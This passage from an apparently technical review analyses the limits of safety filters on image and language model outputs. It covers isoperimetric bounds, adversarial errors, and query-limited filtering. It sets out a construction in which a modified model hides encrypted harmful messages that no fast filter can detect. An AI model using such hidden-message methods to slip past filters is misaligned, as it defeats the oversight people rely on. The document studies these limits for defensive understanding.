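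The limits would be weaker for a filter when unsafe images are rare. With ten equally common classes, a shift of 0.16 in latent space is enough to move a quarter of the images into a different class. With only two classes, safe and unsafe, and 1% of images unsafe, the shift needed to move a quarter of them rises to 1.65.

### Steep generators

The theorem depends on nearby latents giving similar pictures, which they don't always do in real generators. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Diffusion*, generated 11 images along a path between two random latents for each of 500 prompts, then measured how much the pixel distance between successive images varied. Perfectly even changes would score 0. Stable Diffusion scored 38.63, and a version they trained to be smoother scored 16.54. But each step on such a path covers about 18 to 20 units, so the test doesn't show what happens over a distance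 of 2.33.

Smoother generators are useful for editing pictures, but the theorem implies that they also bring benign and unsafe outputs closer together. A good generator can only be so smooth. When Guo and colleagues increased the pressure toward smoothness tenfold, a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 12.11 to 17.44.

A steep generator can cross the border so quickly that few of its images fall near it. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculate how steep it has to be. They apply the isoperimetric inequality to a Lipschitz map, and the same calculation works for a generator followed by an encoder. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a filter gives each image one score, and that the scores of benign and unsafe images follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the two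 kinds are equally common and their means are a distance $D$ apart, the map from latents to scores must satisfy

$$L \ge \exp\left(\frac{D^2}{8}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to filters with a threshold halfway between the means:

| Miss rate and false alarm rate | Distance between the means | Minimum value of $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.29 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 4.65 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 6.18 | 118 |
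| One in a million | 9.51 | About 81,000 |

A continuous map can therefore separate its outputs very well. An empty gap would require an infinite $L$, but an error rate of 0.1% requires only that the map stretch distances by a factor of about 118 somewhere near the border. Diffusion models can do this because they apply their network many times. If each of 50 steps stretches the same direction by 10%, together they stretch it by a factor of about 117.

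Salmona and colleagues confirmed this on simple data with two well-separated groups. Their diffusion model produced almost no samples between the groups, although its network was less steep than an older kind of generator's, which performed worse. They consider it an open question whether natural images form separate groups.

Large generators also seem to have regions where a small change in the noise produces a large change in the image. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) explains that the map from noise to images preserves probability, so where images are sparse, it must stretch a small region of noise over a large region of image space. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, errors in reconstructing a given image were larger where the map stretched more. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on the stretching. This limit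 rises when groups of images are far apart and little noise remains, which would allow sharp changes late in denoising.

None of these studies measured how steeply the encoder's features change where benign images turn into unsafe ones. Researchers could measure this by taking two seeds that give opposite labels for the same prompt, moving between their latents in small steps, and recording the features at each step. Until they do, they can't tell from the theory whether images near the border are common or rare in a real service.

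### Low average error, with errors close by

A filter can avoid mistakes even when many latents lie near the border. In the example where an image is unsafe if its latent's first number exceeds 2.33, a filter that applies exactly that rule is always right. The lowest possible average error depends on the total variation distance between the two classes, and neither continuity nor the isoperimetric inequality limits that distance.

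However, the filter has to find the border precisely. In the same example, half the unsafe latents are within 0.25 of the border, because a bell curve falls off quickly. A threshold only 0.1 too high would miss 24% of the unsafe images. A steep map makes it easier to place the threshold accurately, because it turns a small distance between latents into a large one between features.

The isoperimetric inequality also applies to the filter's mistakes. Suppose that 1% of outputs are unsafe and the filter misses 1% of those, or 0.01% of all outputs. Half of all starting latents are then within 3.72 of one that leads to a miss. If a second filter caught 99% of those misses, this distance would rise only to 4.75. To keep half of the latents at least 12.8 away, which is a tenth of their length, the operator would need to keep misses below about $10^{-37}$ of all outputs.

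Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that real image classifiers behave much like this. They added random noise to photographs until a classifier was wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the smallest change that caused an error. For most photographs, that change was about as large as it would be if the boundary were flat. For example, with 3,072 pixel values and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error across a flat boundary is only 0.23 away. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar link between the error rate and the average distance to an error for points on a high-dimensional sphere.

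These results assume that the filter makes at least some errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) covers classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs. Small changes to those inputs can still defeat them if the two classes are close enough, as measured by how far the items of one class would have to move to match those of the other.

### Harm that takes too long to detect

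Total variation distance determines how well the best possible filter can perform, given unlimited running time. Filters used in practice have limited time, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for language models, this limit can make output filtering impossible.

It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps that can't run in parallel. The proof uses a puzzle based on squaring a number repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, the product of two secret primes. With $n = 77$ and a starting value of 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can reach the answer faster. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and because $(7-1)(11-1) =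 60$, they can replace that exponent with the remainder of 1,024 divided by 60, which is 4, and calculate $2^4 = 16$. With very large primes and a huge number of squarings, cryptographers believe there is no practical shortcut without the primes.

A language model uses random bits to choose each word. Ball and colleagues construct a modified model that replaces these bits with a puzzle and an encrypted message. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the text looks like the original model's output. They also define a measure of harm that recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle and rates the text by its hidden message. They place no limit on how long this takes.

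Such a modified model and measure of harm provably exist for every language model whose output is random enough. The modified model is about as fast as the original, and its outputs are harmful by that measure. Yet no filter within the time limit, even one that runs for longer than the model, can distinguish them from ordinary outputs noticeably better than by guessing. If the original model's outputs are harmless, the total variation distance between the two kinds of text is close to 1, so a filter with unlimited computing time could separate them almost perfectly.

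This result may not apply to images that are visibly harmful. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. A person can usually recognize explicit nudity or gore easily, and current guards recognize many of these images quickly. The theorem is more relevant to images whose harm depends on hidden data or distant consequences. For example, a picture of a dog with an encrypted message in its pixels could be dangerous to someone with the key, but most content policies would treat it as an ordinary picture. Even for images with hidden or distant harms, the theorem proves only that every fast filter fails for some model and some measure of harm. It doesn't show that any existing generator behaves this way.

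The paper's main theorem concerns prompt filters that are much faster than the model. It constructs a model that can decode harmful instructions from prompts the filter classifies as harmless. A plain diffusion model with a fixed text encoder seems unlikely to be able to do this. A system that reasons at length before generating an image, like the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, is closer to the model in the theorem. But a filter on finished images could still catch a visibly unsafe picture from such a system.

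### Filters with a limited number of attempts

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that safety training usually makes a language model's harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. A filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt may then fail to remove all the harm that remains.

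They tested three main kinds of filter on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The simplest one samples several answers and returns the one with the lowest risk score, based on keywords. The table shows the share of harmful answers with this filter:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
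| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

With 64 queries, 9% to 29% of answers were still harmful across the three kinds of filter. Dutt and colleagues call this a "harm floor" because it levels off above zero, but the rates were still falling slowly. For the largest model, the last increase in queries removed a quarter of the remaining harm.

The limit on queries probably explains little of the floor. If every answer from the smallest model had a 42% chance of being harmful and the filter could always recognize a harmless one, all 16 samples would be harmful for only about one prompt in a million, but the measured rate was 28%. Either some prompts led to harmful answers nearly every time, or selecting by risk score often failed to pick a harmless answer. Dutt and colleagues report that the harmful answers that passed often had an educational framing or included disclaimers, which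 keywords handle poorly. The test also used keywords, without human review, to label answers as harmful, so the measured rates are uncertain.

The paper also presents a general lower limit on harm for any filter with a fixed number of queries. This limit can hold only if the filter has to return one of the model's answers. A filter that may return nothing can reduce harm to zero by blocking every request, but its false alarm rate would be 100%, and the experiments didn't measure false alarms. Image services can return nothing, so the measured lower limit doesn't apply to them directly.
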